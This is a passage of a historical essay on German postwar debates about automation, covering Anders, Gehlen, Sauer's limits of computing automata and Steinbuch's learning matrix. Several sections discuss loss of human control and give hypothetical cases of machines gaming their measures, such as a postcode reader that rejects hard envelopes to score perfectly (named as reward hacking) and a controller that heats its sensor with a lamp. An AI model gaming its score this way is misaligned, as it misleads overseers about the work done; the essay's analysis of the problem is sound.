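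Anders calls the growing distance between people and their products the "Promethean gap" (*prometheisches Gefälle*) and attributes it to human abilities developing at different speeds. People can build a hydrogen bomb without being able to picture what it would do, and can bomb hundreds of thousands of others without being able to mourn them or feel remorse. Anders tells of an American bomber pilot who entered a monastery after the war to try to grasp what he had done. Newspapers quoted the pilot as saying "I still don't get it" after a year there.

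Anders also denies that devices are simply means to an end. People choose a means after freely choosing a purpose, whereas devices determine much of life before anyone gets to choose. When he said this about television at a conference, someone in the audience objected that people can switch the set off. Anders replied that such a person still lives among people who know the world through broadcasts, and that organisers already arrange real events to broadcast well. Each device also depends on others, so giving up one upsets a whole way of life.

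Anders is right that one household's refusal changes very little, but one of his own examples suggests that a whole society can refuse. He describes the dispute over abolishing the atomic bomb as a debate about whether to destroy a device, which would be pointless if nobody could decide to do it. Anders admits that he exaggerates and defends this as a method, comparing it to using a microscope. Unlike microscope users, who know the magnification, his readers cannot tell how far he has exaggerated.

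Anders does not give products aims of their own, though he sometimes writes as if they made demands. He fears that people will submit, reshaping themselves to fit a world of devices that nobody chose as a whole. The computer plays only a small part in his introduction, where he calls a computing machine with a person standing in front of it the most classical of surrealist pictures. Later in the book he writes about the shame people feel before devices more perfect than they are.

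Anders's idea of a Promethean gap, that people can make more than they can imagine, is relevant to whether makers can control a machine. To supervise it, they need both a switch and enough of an idea of what the machine might do to know when to use the switch. If they can't imagine what it might do, they may use the switch too late. Anders draws this conclusion about bombs but does not extend it to automata.

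Arnold Gehlen (1957), in *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* ("The Soul in the Technical Age"), traces technology to human weakness. Günther had already borrowed from him the idea that making tools for distant purposes sets people apart. Gehlen holds that humans lack specialised organs and reliable instincts, so no natural environment suits them and they have to alter the one they find. Weapons replace organs people lack, hammers and telephones strengthen organs they have, and carts save them effort. An aeroplane does all three, since it replaces missing wings, outperforms any bird and saves the traveller effort.

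Gehlen uses Hermann Schmidt's three-stage account to explain automation. With a tool, a person supplies the force and the thought. A power machine supplies the force, and an automaton supplies the thought as well, so it achieves "the purpose that we have set ourselves" without further physical or mental effort from people.

Like Lincke in the nineteenth century, Gehlen sees a control loop in human action. He finds the same loop in the body's regulation of blood pressure. He thinks a car that steers itself is technically conceivable, but he warns against concluding that engineers have understood life. The loop and the organism have the same form but are made of fundamentally different parts, and no technical copy of cell division exists.

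Gehlen therefore doesn't expect machines with aims of their own either. But there is a hint of submission in his account of why technology advances. He thinks an unconscious drive pushes people to transfer their work to the outside world, and quotes the industrialist Walther Rathenau, who said that mechanisation had grown up without anyone intending it. Elsewhere Gehlen writes that the experimental attitude of modern science and technology is spreading as irresistibly as fate. If so, it is hard to see who could stop it. Still, Gehlen mostly explains this process and sounds much less alarmed by it than Anders.

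His theory is hard to test because almost any device replaces, strengthens or relieves something, and so fits it. It also treats all relief alike, although an automaton that takes over checking and correcting may leave its owner unable to notice a mistake, while a passenger in a cart can still see where it is going. Keeping the choice of purpose is useful to people only if they can still judge whether the machine has achieved that purpose.

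### Lost jobs and lost control

Gehlen's book has only a few pages on automation, and *Die Ersetzung des Menschen?* (Hessler 2015) finds that people arguing about automatic factories hardly noticed him. They worried mostly about work. The trade unions often cited Wiener's popular book, which had described mass unemployment in frightening terms. They concentrated on wages, retraining and shorter hours, and left most of the argument about humans and machines to engineers and the press. Nobody in the debate, including the unions, rejected automation altogether.

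Public anxiety about machines was widespread in West Germany even though few people had yet lost their jobs to one. German factories had little automation at the time, so contributors to the debate relied on American examples. West Germany reached full employment in 1961, and at a union conference in 1963 Ludwig Rosenberg warned that the boom was temporarily hiding the effects of automation.

Contributors to this debate used the words *Steuerung* (steering) and *Kontrolle* (control or checking) for jobs in a factory, which makes the debate easy to misread. Carlo Schmid, the Social Democrat who had spoken of a second industrial revolution, thought the decisive feature of automation was that machines steer and check other machines. The American union leader Walter Reuther said that automation replaced human judgement with mechanical judgement. Both men were describing control that passes from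 a worker to a machine, and the factory owner may still have as much control as before.

If a steelworks replaces forty men at the levers of a rolling mill with a computer, the men lose control of the mill and probably their jobs. Management can still stop, reprogram or sell the computer, so management's control over production has, if anything, increased. With the air-defence system in Baranowsky's essay, by contrast, the people in charge may no longer be able to check the decision they are responsible for, even if nobody loses a job. Evidence about unemployment cannot show whether this is happening, and a promise of retraining does not prevent it.

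Reuther added that the machine's decision, unlike the human one, could be made infallible. This is plausible only for decisions with a settled right answer. A computer programmed to reject every steel sheet thinner than 2 mm may apply that rule without error, but if the customer needs 3 mm, it will still accept sheets that are too thin.

The two fears overlap in the case of the person who watches an automatic plant. Newspapers, sociologists and unions described long hours of doing nothing, combined with the strain of waiting for a fault. *Der Spiegel* reported that some firms even allowed table tennis. At a conference, the former chancellor Hans Luther described underemployment that demanded extreme nervous concentration. The complaint was about bad working conditions, but it also concerned control, since this bored and tense person was supposed to step in when the machine went wrong.

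Luther also compared humanity with the dinosaurs, whose heads were tiny for their enormous bodies. He asked whether people might also perish if their heads, the seat of the mind, shrank. He worried about what happens to people who no longer need to think, a concern closer to Anders's than to the fear of a robot revolt.

### The engineers' journal and the human as master

Engineers answered these fears in the VDI's journal, the *VDI-Zeitschrift*. In the early 1950s, its contributors often described people as the weak point of production. One contributor complained that human reactions could no longer keep up with the speed of machines. In 1954 O. Kroh wrote that technical devices could in principle replace people, in some cases even in rational thought. Another contributor imagined an ideal factory that would run entirely without people, except for someone to press a button to start it and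 another to stop it.

Hessler argues that the engineers soon changed their tone and promised that automation would free workers from the rhythm of the machine and make them its masters. Siegfried Balke, the minister for atomic affairs, wrote in 1957 that people would not be "dethroned" by their mechanical creatures but would remain masters of the tools they had made. He thought the human mind and its creativity gave people a special position, because automata would take over only routine mental work. But he did not take all such talk seriously, remarking that speakers on festive occasions were expected to pay tribute to the human mind and assure everyone that people stood at the centre of everything.

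Hessler attributes the new tone to the engineers' need to defend themselves. After the war, the industrial killing and the atomic bomb, many Germans felt that technology had escaped human control, and engineers felt that they were on trial. But people had failed to control each other rather than their machines, since a bomber's crew does control its bomb. An assurance that workers would be masters of their machines did not really address this.

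The change was not clear-cut. In a 1954 article, Kroh called people replaceable but also urged readers to become aware of humanity's special position. In 1956, Anton Steeger complained about slow human reactions but promised in the same article that automation would make people the rulers of the machine again.

Steeger's two claims are hard to reconcile. If a machine works too fast for a person to follow, the person can stop it only after something has gone wrong. That may be enough for a bottling plant, where a late stop means some broken glass, but it would not be enough for an alarm system for nuclear war. Whether a person is the master of a machine depends on how quickly they can notice a fault and how much damage the machine can do in the meantime. The engineers whom Hessler quotes describe the master but give no figures for either.

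The special position of humans would not settle whether machines could slip from their control. Even if only people are creative and machines never do more than routine work, a machine can still run on after its operator has lost track of it, just as a steam boiler can explode. The argument was better suited to reassuring people about their dignity, which many felt was under threat.

In the passages Hessler quotes, the journal's articles say that machines can surpass humans at particular tasks but not in general intelligence. They also deny that machines will escape human control, and they do not discuss a machine that works perfectly towards the wrong goal.

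### Sauer and the machine that does only what people assign to it

The mathematician Robert Sauer gave a more technical reply in *Rechenautomaten, ihr Leistungsvermögen und seine Grenzen* ("Computing Automata, Their Capabilities and Limits", 1962). He had delivered the text as a lecture on 2 December 1961 to the Bavarian Academy of Sciences in Munich, which had just set up a commission on electronic computing. The PERM computer at Munich's technical university, in use since 1955, carried out about 7,000 operations a second, while the American STRETCH, probably the fastest computer of the time, carried out about 300,000.

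Sauer defines a computing automaton by its program, a list of elementary commands that the machine carries out step by step without human intervention. Such a machine can solve every task for which there is an algorithm, a procedure that leads to the solution in a finite number of steps. In principle it does the same as a person following written instructions, but its speed and accuracy make it far superior in practice. Because numbers can stand for other signs, it can also translate formal languages, prove theorems and play chess, although the chess machines of 1961 could match mediocre players at most.

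According to Sauer, machine translation works fairly well for simple factual texts but handles ambiguous words poorly. In a well-known joke, a machine translates "out of sight, out of mind" into another language and back again, and returns "invisible idiot". Sauer thinks any machine must fail at a modern lyric poem, where much of the meaning is implied. Computers have since translated a great deal of poetry, often well enough to be useful.

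Logic sets a firmer limit on machines. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm, and therefore no computing automaton, can solve certain problems. The best-known example is whether any given program will ever stop. Sauer uses this result to show how little machines can do, but it equally limits what the people in charge of them can foresee. No general method lets them predict what every program will do, although they can analyse many individual programs.

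Sauer says that nobody can yet tell how much mental activity an automaton might simulate, and that this depends on how far the brain itself works like an automaton. He doubts that storing multiplication tables in a machine is comparable to a child's learning, and suggests that it is more like operating on the child's brain.

Sauer is less careful with the test proposed by the British mathematician Alan Turing, in which a person exchanges messages with someone or something in another room and has to decide whether it is human. He reports a game that his colleague H. Cremer devised to make the test look absurd. The questioner asks whether the lemons in a famous line by Goethe could be oranges, and the answer is no, because the metre would break. The questioner then asks whether they could be cannons. A machine might answer no, because cannons do not bloom, or yes, because it has stored Erich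 Kästner's parody of the poem. Sauer concludes that such answers cannot reveal whether a machine gave them. This is hardly an objection to Turing's test, since a machine passes it when the questioner can't tell.

At the end of the lecture, Sauer gives the most common argument against fears of uncontrolled machines, that program-controlled automata will only ever be able to do what people have assigned to them, however far the technology advances. Although he knows that "never" is a risky word in forecasts, he says that such an automaton will never be an independent partner of humans. To become one, it would have to invent programs and set itself problems, which seems absurd to him.

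The statement that a machine does only what its makers programmed it to do can mean several things.

- The machine carries out the commands in its program.
- The programmer knows in advance what the machine will do.
- What the machine does is what the programmer wanted.
- The programmer can stop the machine or change what it does.

A working machine of Sauer's kind meets the first description by definition. The others are separate claims, and ruling out a loss of control requires at least some of them.

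Sauer himself explains why foresight can fail. A computer's commands include conditional jumps, which tell it to continue at a different point in the program if, say, a number it has just calculated is not positive. The machine's course therefore depends on intermediate results that emerge only during the calculation, and Sauer says nobody can foresee it when the program goes in.

Even a simple program can surprise its programmer. One such program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, it needs 10 steps, but starting from 27, it needs 111 and reaches a peak of 9,232 on the way. The machine has no will of its own and has not departed from its program. The programmer wrote every rule and could explain each step afterwards, but would hardly have guessed the difference.

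A machine can also follow its program without producing the result people want. A programmer might tell an air-defence computer to raise the alarm whenever radar echoes exceed a certain strength. If a large flock of geese produces such echoes, the computer will raise the alarm as instructed. The fault lies in the instruction, and the computer makes matters worse by following it exactly. Whether anyone can stop it in time depends on the switch, the people on duty and the minutes available, and we can't judge any of these from the fact that it follows a program.

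Baranowsky considers the objection that scientists, not invisible angels, inspire the electronic brain. He replies that people don't produce ideas out of nothing either, but also combine what they have experienced and learned, and that storing knowledge is not the same as taking orders. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a machine cannot be independent because everything in it came from outside. But it doesn't show that the machines of 1963 were as independent as people, since independence also depends heavily on what a system can do with what it has received.

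Sauer anticipates such a reply and says that stretching the concept of the automaton to include the human brain turns the problem into a quarrel about words. But whether the brain works like an automaton is a factual question, as he himself had said a few minutes earlier. If it does, at least one automaton already invents programs and sets itself problems, and the idea of another is no longer absurd.

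By 1961, machines had already taken over some of the work of programming. Sauer describes how a computer translates a mathematician's formulas into its own commands using the programming language ALGOL, which F. L. Bauer and Klaus Samelson had helped initiate. He could answer that people had supplied both the formulas and the translation rules. This answer is harder to give for learning machines such as Steinbuch's, because part of what determines their behaviour was not written by a person.

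Sauer expects machines to surpass people at calculation, leaves open how far they might imitate thought, and rejects the idea that they could become independent. He does not discuss machines that do harm by following their instructions. He concludes that people alone are responsible for making automata a blessing and not a threat to freedom, and that no automaton can do this for them. Baranowsky would have agreed about the responsibility, but the air-defence computer in his essay also did only what people had assigned it to do, which was to judge whether an attack was under way.

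## Steinbuch's learning matrix and machines that find their own solutions

In December 1961 Sauer told the Bavarian Academy that a machine inventing its own programs seemed absurd. Karl Steinbuch had by then been arguing for more than two years that engineers needed such machines. As a first step towards them he had designed the learning matrix (*Lernmatrix*), which can learn, for example, which letter a pattern of light and dark represents. The device is simple, and an engineer can follow everything it does. Steinbuch expected later learning machines to find solutions their designers had not thought of. It is much harder to tell whether machines of that kind do what people want.

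### From the navy to a chair in Karlsruhe

Steinbuch (1917–2005) was the fifth child of a master baker in Cannstatt, near Stuttgart. According to the biography in the KIT-Archiv, the archive of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, he began to study physics in 1938 and had to join the army a year later. He served in France and Russia, with breaks for his studies, and took his doctorate in 1944 while on leave from the front, with a thesis on the rotation of symmetrical bodies in viscous fluids. From early 1944 he worked on naval technology, first on direction finders at AEG in Berlin and then on a one-man torpedo at a testing station in Eckernförde. He had also joined the Nazi Party.

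After the war Steinbuch was part-owner of a radio shop. In September 1948 he joined Standard Elektrik Lorenz (SEL) in Stuttgart, where he ran laboratories and development for ten years, working first on amplifiers and later on electronic switching for telephone networks. In 1954 he began to press for transistors in place of vacuum tubes. Widrow, Hartenstein and Hecht-Nielsen (2005) recall in their obituary, *1917 Karl Steinbuch 2005*, that computers with tubes typically spent more than half their time in maintenance. They call the ER 56, which SEL completed under Steinbuch's leadership, Europe's first fully transistorised digital computer. It took 0.3 milliseconds to do an addition, according to a tribute in the computing-centre newsletter RZ-Mitteilungen (1997).

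Steinbuch thought his most important work at SEL was a system he built in 1956 and 1957 to automate orders and dispatch for the mail-order company Quelle. He called it an "Informatik-System", and "Informatik" later became the German name for computer science.

The technical university in Karlsruhe wanted someone with practical experience for its chair in telecommunications, and appointed Steinbuch in 1958. According to Aumann, Steinbuch moved the chair from telephone engineering towards information processing. By 1960 his institute had a separate group for pattern recognition. He remained a paid adviser to his old employer, SEL, which therefore had a stake in his next inventions.

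In the early 1990s, Hecht-Nielsen asked Steinbuch how he had come to invent the learning matrix. Steinbuch said that watching his children learn had given him an intense desire to understand learning and thinking. His reasons in print were more practical. In a lecture in Karlsruhe in June 1959, he said that the main difficulty with automata was writing their programs. This had become routine for numerical work, but for some other tasks engineers did not even have a working hypothesis. His examples were finding new mathematical laws by manipulating logical relations, and combining words into meaningful, grammatical sentences in machine translation. He argued that if nobody could write the program, the automaton would have to find the necessary steps itself.

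### How the matrix learns

Steinbuch first described the learning matrix in print in 1961, as a technical imitation of the conditioned reflex. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had shown that if a dog repeatedly hears a signal just before it gets food, it will eventually salivate at the signal alone. The matrix forms a similar link between two things that occur together.

Steinbuch's learning matrix is a grid of wires. The wires running in one direction stand for features, such as whether a particular spot on a card is dark, and the wires crossing them stand for meanings, such as the letter A. At each crossing, an element can connect the two wires more or less strongly.

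Steinbuch distinguished two phases. In the learning phase (*Lernphase*), the circuit receives a set of features together with its meaning and strengthens the connections where the active lines cross. In the phase of use (*Kannphase*, literally the "can" phase), it receives only the features. Each meaning line collects the signals from its connections, and the line with the best match gives the answer.

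Suppose the matrix has learned two meanings from four features, where 1 means a feature is present and 0 means it is absent. Meaning A has the features 1010 and meaning B has 1100. The machine then reads a card with a speck of dirt on it, which produces 1011.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Agreements with the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Meaning A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
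| Meaning B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A wins by three agreements to one, although the input matches neither pattern exactly.

The count includes agreement on absent features. A circuit can register this if each feature has two lines, one that carries a signal when the feature is present and another when it is absent. Without the second line, a matrix that had learned 1000 and 1100 could not distinguish them when shown 1000, because each would score one. With both lines, 1000 scores four and 1100 scores three.

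Steinbuch and Piske (1963), in *Learning Matrices and Their Applications*, describe this choice of the most similar meaning as maximum likelihood decoding, which means choosing the meaning that makes the observed input most probable. To see why counting agreements can achieve this, assume that every feature has the same probability *p* of being misread, that *p* is below one half, and that errors occur independently. If an input differs from a learned pattern in *d* of *n* places, the probability that the pattern would produce that input is

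*p*^*d* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *d*)

This is largest where *d* is smallest. At a misreading rate of one in ten, the probability that meaning A produces 1011 is 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 7.3 per cent. Meaning B needs three errors to produce it, which has a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9, or 0.09 per cent. If both meanings are equally common, A is therefore 81 times as likely.

Steinbuch and Piske add that the matrix tolerates disturbed inputs only within limits, as the same example shows. A and B differ only in the second and third features. If the dirt had hidden the third feature of an A, the machine would have read 1000, which matches A and B equally well, in three features each. If it had misread both the second and third features, it would have read a perfect B. A matrix that always chooses the best match will also answer when no match is good. Given 0101, it reports B, which matches in only two of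 the four features, because A matches in none. An engineer can prevent this by making the machine reject weak matches, but must then choose a threshold.

The matrix also works backwards. Activating the line for meaning A makes the features 1010 appear on the feature lines. Steinbuch and Piske distinguish a binary version, in which each connection reflects how often a feature and a meaning have occurred together, from a non-binary version, in which each connection stores a value proportional to the feature. The non-binary matrix could also handle some systematic changes, such as a shift in the whole set of features. Its main technical difficulty was storing values between "on" and "off" at every crossing. Experiments in the 1960s showed that transfluxors, a kind of magnetic storage element, could do this.

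These designs were also built. Photographs taken between 1958 and 1965, catalogued in the Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's *Wissenschaftliche Aktivitäten*, show a digital learning matrix with its relays and a separate analogue one. ZKM's *Lernmatrix*, a page from the Center for Art and Media in Karlsruhe, describes a 1969 example that reads the five vowels in upper and lower case. Photocells capture the letter and send signals to a matrix of two hundred relays, which learns the shapes and can then recognise letters that differ somewhat from them.

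### What the matrix can and cannot surprise its maker with

A person decides what the matrix learns, because someone has to supply the correct meaning with every example. It can answer only with meanings it has been taught. In that respect, it fits Sauer's claim that automata do only what people have assigned to them.

But the designer no longer determines the machine's behaviour alone. Two identical matrices will respond differently if their teachers show them different cards, and an engineer who knows only the wiring can't predict the responses. The teacher may also train the matrix on something unintended. If every card with an A happens to have a smudge in the same corner, the matrix will link the smudge to A as firmly as it links the crossbar, because the circuit registers only what occurs together. It may then do well on the teacher's cards and badly on clean ones.

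This is easy to correct in a machine with a few hundred relays. An engineer can inspect the crossings, find the one for the smudge and teach the machine again with better cards. So the maker stays in control of the matrix, even though it can behave in surprising ways.

Bernard Widrow at Stanford had designed a different learning device, the ADALINE, which compares its answer with the correct one and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. It is therefore a feedback loop in the strict sense, with the correct answer as the set value. A matrix that only counts what occurs together does not correct itself this way. Widrow invited Steinbuch to Stanford in 1964 to compare the two approaches, and they published their conclusions jointly the following year.

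People disagreed about whether the matrix also explained anything about the brain. Helmar Frank, then Steinbuch's assistant, wrote in 1961 that their aim was not to copy organisms as exactly as possible but to replace people in certain mental tasks by the simplest technical means. He still thought that the matrix and the nervous system might share some basic features. The computer scientist F. L. Bauer, in a 2006 interview with Aumann, called the matrix utter humbug and crudely mechanistic. His objection is to the matrix as a model of the brain and does not bear on how well it can read vowels.

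### Trying out actions inside the machine

The learning automaton that Steinbuch had described in his 1959 lecture would recognise patterns and also contain an internal model of the outside world. Before acting, it would use the model to predict the world's probable reaction to each of several possible actions. It would then carry out only the action expected to produce the desired reaction.

Suppose such an automaton controls the gate of a reservoir, and the operators want the water to stand at 4.0 metres in an hour. The automaton tests three actions in its model. Opening the gate by 10 centimetres leaves the water at 4.3 metres, 20 centimetres brings it to 4.0, and 30 centimetres to 3.7. The automaton then opens the real gate by 20 centimetres. If the water ends up at 4.1 metres, it can correct the model and do better next time.

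A thermostat reacts only after the room gets cold. The automaton with a model makes most of its mistakes internally, where they do no harm. If it can generate enough possible actions and predict their results, it can choose one without being told, and so it might find solutions that nobody has given it.

The computers of Steinbuch's day had too little memory to hold a model of a complicated world, so he concluded that learning automata would be useful only where fairly simple models were enough. He considered this limit temporary because computer memories were growing fast, and he expected learning systems to become very important in many fields over the coming decades. They did, though rather later than his wording suggests.

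Steinbuch treated the model's simplicity as a limit on the machine's usefulness, but it can also make the machine dangerous. A model of the reservoir that contains only the gate and the water level leaves out the campers on the bank downstream. The automaton will find that opening the gate by 20 centimetres has exactly the desired result, and the released water will soak the campers. This happens even though the machine is working properly and predicted the water level perfectly, because it tests only whether the desired reaction occurs and cannot count anything outside the model against an action.

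More memory would help with this only if someone also told the machine that flooding a campsite is bad. Without that instruction, a machine with a better model would predict the flood accurately and still open the gate.

### Functions the designer had not thought of

In 1962 Steinbuch went further in an article for the journal of the VDI, where other engineers had been promising readers that people would remain the masters of their machines. He wrote that "mutation and selection" of the program, the method by which living things had developed their mental abilities, could improve the functioning of learning automata beyond anything already known. In the process, he wrote, the automaton would develop forms of functioning that its designer "had not thought of at all".

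The machine copies its program with a small random change and runs both versions on the same tasks. It keeps the version that scores better and repeats the process with that one. Most changes make the program worse and are discarded. After many thousands of rounds, the surviving program may be far better than the original without anyone having written it.

There may also be nobody who understands the resulting program. Programmers can usually explain why they put a command in a program, but nobody had such a reason for a command that got there by chance and stayed because the score went up. An engineer who wants to know what that command does has to study the program almost as a biologist studies an animal.

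The method also depends completely on the score. For example, the post office might want a machine to read postcodes and score each version by the percentage of attempted codes it reads correctly. The first version attempts all 1,000 envelopes and gets 900 right, so it scores 90 per cent. A random change then produces a version that rejects all but the 50 envelopes with the clearest handwriting. It reads all 50 correctly and scores 100 per cent, so selection keeps it, and the post office has to sort the other 950 by hand.

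The designer had not thought of this solution. It scores better on the chosen measure as literally defined, so the fault lies in the measure. Developers of AI systems now call this reward hacking, and it is a standard problem in training. The post office could easily fix its measure by counting a rejected envelope as a failure. Fixing a measure is harder when nobody notices what has happened, or when people cannot express what they want as a number.

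Steinbuch's comparison with evolution is meant to encourage the reader, since the method has already produced intelligence once. It is less encouraging for a designer who wants to keep control of the result. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, but the intelligent creatures it produced do not make that their goal, and some of them invented contraception.

Steinbuch's circuit also falls far short of this vision. According to Aumann, Steinbuch saw the matrix as a model for learning in general, including creative learning without a teacher, and thought it could help a computer improve itself by trial and error. The machine would store the best solution to an unfamiliar task, then reuse it or develop it further when a similar task came up. The matrix could store which solution goes with which task, but because it is a grid that links features with meanings, something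 else would have to produce the attempts and judge them.

### A given scale of values

Steinbuch's group worked on a machine with a standard for judging its own behaviour. They connected two or more matrices to form what he called the autonomous learning matrix dipole. Steinbuch and Lipp (1965) presented it in *Der autonome Lernmatrix-Dipol*, in a volume on teaching machines edited by Frank. Because a matrix works in both directions, one matrix in such a pair could turn a situation into a meaning and the other could turn that meaning into output signals. Aumann explains that combining matrices let engineers build more complex adaptive structures, including ones with internal models that learned.

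Steinbuch described the dipole as a system that adapts to a given outside world according to a "given scale of values" (*vorgegebene Werteskala*). The scale has the same role as the thermostat's 20 °C setting, but a learning device may have more ways to satisfy it than opening and closing a valve. If the device also controlled a lamp next to the temperature sensor, it might learn that the lamp keeps the reading at 20 °C with much less electricity than the heating. It would then be very well adapted to its scale of values, but the people in the room would be freezing.

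Calling the scale "given" therefore leaves out most of the difficulty. Someone has to choose the scale, write it in a form a circuit can use, and notice when the machine satisfies it in an unwelcome way. Any error in the scale matters more as the machine gets better at adapting. Engineers may be able to manage all this, since they can test the machine, correct the scale and switch it off, but that claim needs an argument, and Steinbuch doesn't give one in the passages Aumann quotes.

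He sees no danger there either. He presents functions the designer had not thought of as an advantage, and his phrase about the scale of values only describes what the dipole does. On the four questions, he clearly expects in his writings on learning automata that machines will surpass people at particular tasks, since the automata are meant to solve problems for which nobody can write a program. His views on general intelligence appear in his popular book *Automat und Mensch*. The quoted passages don't address control or goals. He does not claim there that people will always stay in control, as Balke and Sauer did, or warn that they might lose it.

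The silence is understandable, given what his machines could do. A relay circuit that confuses two vowels does no harm, and engineers struggling to make a machine learn anything have little reason to worry that it will learn too well. But Steinbuch regarded the small memory as a temporary obstacle and was writing about the machines that would follow. He described a machine that finds its own solutions and one that depends on values people have given it. These two ideas are most of what is needed to state the worry about goals, but he does not combine them in the quoted passages.

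### From magic wand to museum piece

In August 1960 Steinbuch wrote to one of SEL's directors that the matrix was "a magic wand for learning processes". He admitted in the same letter that he could hardly name an immediate application but was sure it would open up entirely new fields. SEL hoped to hold the patents exclusively and to mass-produce the circuit. Steinbuch wanted money, help with the patents and the use of a large company's facilities to build an industrial prototype.

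A year later he asked SEL to take over the whole project. He imagined a small laboratory that would work on learning automata and character recognition without deadlines. SEL's management had meanwhile decided to restrict such long-term development. In November 1961, less than three months after his request, SEL told him that it could no longer promise effective support and that he was free to look for another industrial partner.

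SEL kept some ties with him. It retained licences for several of his inventions, sent engineers to his meetings and helped him with the legal work. In 1965 he received a patent on the learning matrix, which SEL called the "Steinbuch-Matrix". He planned to offer his patents to other companies, but none wanted to develop the device because he still could not name an application that justified series production. The RZ-Mitteilungen tribute credits the invention with eventually making automatic translation and modern copying and fax technology possible, among other things. This is hard to reconcile with Aumann's account that nobody ever put the matrix into production.

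Instead, the defence ministry's research programme paid for almost all of the institute's work on character recognition, image analysis, self-correcting circuits and adaptive systems during the 1960s. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, an applied research organisation, administered the funds. The military was particularly interested in evaluating aerial photographs automatically, and the research group concentrated on this from 1966. It developed, for example, a scanning system that reduced the information in pictures of the earth's surface so that an ordinary computer could evaluate them reasonably quickly.

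A wrong answer from such a system could matter far more than a misread vowel. A machine that must assign every shape in a photograph to the most similar category it has learned will also assign shapes it has never encountered. Whether this is dangerous depends on what the officers do with the answer and whether the machine's output shows how poor the match was.

Researchers in Jena and Dresden also failed to get lasting results when they used the circuit in psychological and technical work. Frank's institute never used the physical device, although its teaching machines had to adapt to unforeseen classroom situations, the kind of problem that had led Steinbuch to the matrix.

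General-purpose computers eventually made the special hardware unnecessary. In 1968 and 1969 Steinbuch's institute developed an adaptive controller for industry, which classified incoming measurements and learned which output would keep a system stable. The engineers modeled its training on the learning matrix, but instead of building a matrix they wrote a program that simulated both the trainer and the system in training on a digital computer. By about 1970 the institute had 27 academic staff and had given up trying to build the matrix for practical use. Heinz Zemanek later conceded that the matrix had not delivered what "we all" had hoped for, though he thought that Karlsruhe's work on character recognition and adaptive systems would have been unthinkable without it. The vowel reader at the ZKM dates from 1969, when the institute was already simulating learning systems in software.

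## Steinbuch's Automat und Mensch on human and machine intelligence

The learning matrix never went into production, but the thinking behind it reached a large public through Steinbuch's bestseller *Automat und Mensch* ("Automaton and Man"), first published in 1961. Its main thesis is that human mental functions are information processing and that physics is enough to explain them. Steinbuch was more careful about machines. He thought the brain far superior to the computers of his time, and in a 1971 article he suggested that computers might one day be "more intelligent" than people.

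### Four editions

Steinbuch's *Automat und Mensch* (1961) has twenty chapters and the subtitle "On Human and Machine Intelligence". The second edition (1963) also has twenty chapters but is more than 50 percent longer, and its subtitle is "Cybernetic Facts and Hypotheses". The third edition (1965) is revised and enlarged but keeps that subtitle. Steinbuch reworked the text again for the fourth edition (1971), which appeared in a paperback series at 266 pages with the subtitle "On the Way to a Cybernetic Anthropology".

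In German, *Anthropologie* often means a philosophical account of what human beings are, and Steinbuch uses it in this sense. The first subtitle refers to both people and machines, while the last refers to a theory of people, though "on the way to" indicates that the theory is unfinished. The 1971 edition opens with a chapter on this anthropology. It then covers signals, information theory, logic, memory, control and learning automata, and turns to consciousness only on page 206. This order suits the thesis, because readers learn about the engineering before the mind it is supposed to explain.

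Aumann quotes the main thesis of *Automat und Mensch* at length, probably from the fourth edition (1971), although some of the sentences may be older. He takes one quotation from page 258, but the first edition (1961) has only 253 pages. In the fourth, page 258 is the last before the bibliography, and Aumann's other page numbers fall in the opening chapter. The edition matters because computers changed a great deal between 1961 and 1971.

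According to Aumann, Steinbuch increasingly neglected his own research in favour of *Automat und Mensch* and countless lectures and broadcasts. Heinz Zemanek thought that the praise and criticism of the book had given Steinbuch a mission and a popularity very unusual for a professor of engineering. According to Zemanek, Steinbuch wanted to expose the contradiction in how scholars in the humanities, the media and much of the educated public enjoyed the comforts of technology while rejecting it, and considered it normal to know nothing about mathematics, physics or engineering.

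### The thesis and the argument for it

Steinbuch starts from the view that all we can observe of mental functions is that information is received, processed, stored and output. He considers it neither proven nor probable that explaining these functions requires assumptions beyond physics. He believes people can analyse thinking as rationally as they analyse metabolism or muscle movement.

Steinbuch's "thesis of cybernetics" holds that the arrangement and physical interaction of an organism's parts can in principle completely explain both life and thought, so neither requires a soul or a special life force to explain it.

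1. All that anyone observes of mental functions is the intake, processing, storage and output of information.
2. Engineers have built devices for some functions that people until recently considered a monopoly of living things, especially humans.
3. These functions therefore require nothing beyond physics.
4. If engineers can reproduce mental functions one by one, they can in principle reproduce all of them together.
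5. A complete physical explanation of the mind is therefore possible.

The second and third steps are hard to dispute. A machine made of relays and photocells that reads vowels proves that reading vowels does not require a soul, though people might still read them in some other way.

The fourth step leaps from a few functions to all of them. In 1961 machines could perform few functions, and engineers had started with those they could define precisely, such as calculating or recognising printed characters. A critic could say that machines could perform these because they were the mechanical part of thinking. Steinbuch expects such a critic to show why anything more than physics is needed. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to investigate, but it does not establish his thesis, which remains a research programme.

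Günther had rejected the same step in 1952 with his comparison to the Trojan horse. Given his thesis, Steinbuch would have to answer that the arrangement and interaction of the parts already unite the functions, but neither man had an experiment that could decide between their views.

Steinbuch adds that building a technical system as large and complex as the human nervous system is a matter of effort and raises no problem of principle. The effort would have been enormous. A human brain has roughly 86 billion nerve cells, and the vowel reader from his institute had two hundred relays. Even at one relay per nerve cell, which greatly understates what a nerve cell does, matching the brain would take as many relays as 430 million vowel readers.

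The first step also has a weakness, because it describes the mind as an outside observer would see it. A dentist observes that a patient receives a signal from a tooth, processes it and says "ouch". The patient also feels pain, which is not on Steinbuch's list. Steinbuch deals with such cases by saying that every subjective experience corresponds to a physically describable situation of the organism.

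Aumann reads this sentence as an attack on psychophysical parallelism, the view that mental and physical events run side by side. But parallelists also believe that every experience corresponds to a state of the body. A list pairing each kind of pain with a state of the nerves would be useful to a doctor, but it would not explain why those states hurt. To exclude parallelism, Steinbuch needs his stronger claim that the physical parts explain the experience completely, which the correspondence alone does not establish.

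### From a traffic light to a face

The 1961 edition explains in more detail what processing means. In the chapter *Logische Verknüpfungen und Zuordner* ("Logical Connections and Assigners"), Steinbuch describes how signals from different sources combine to form secondary signals. He says that organisms make a very large number of these connections and that people become conscious of only a tiny fraction of them.

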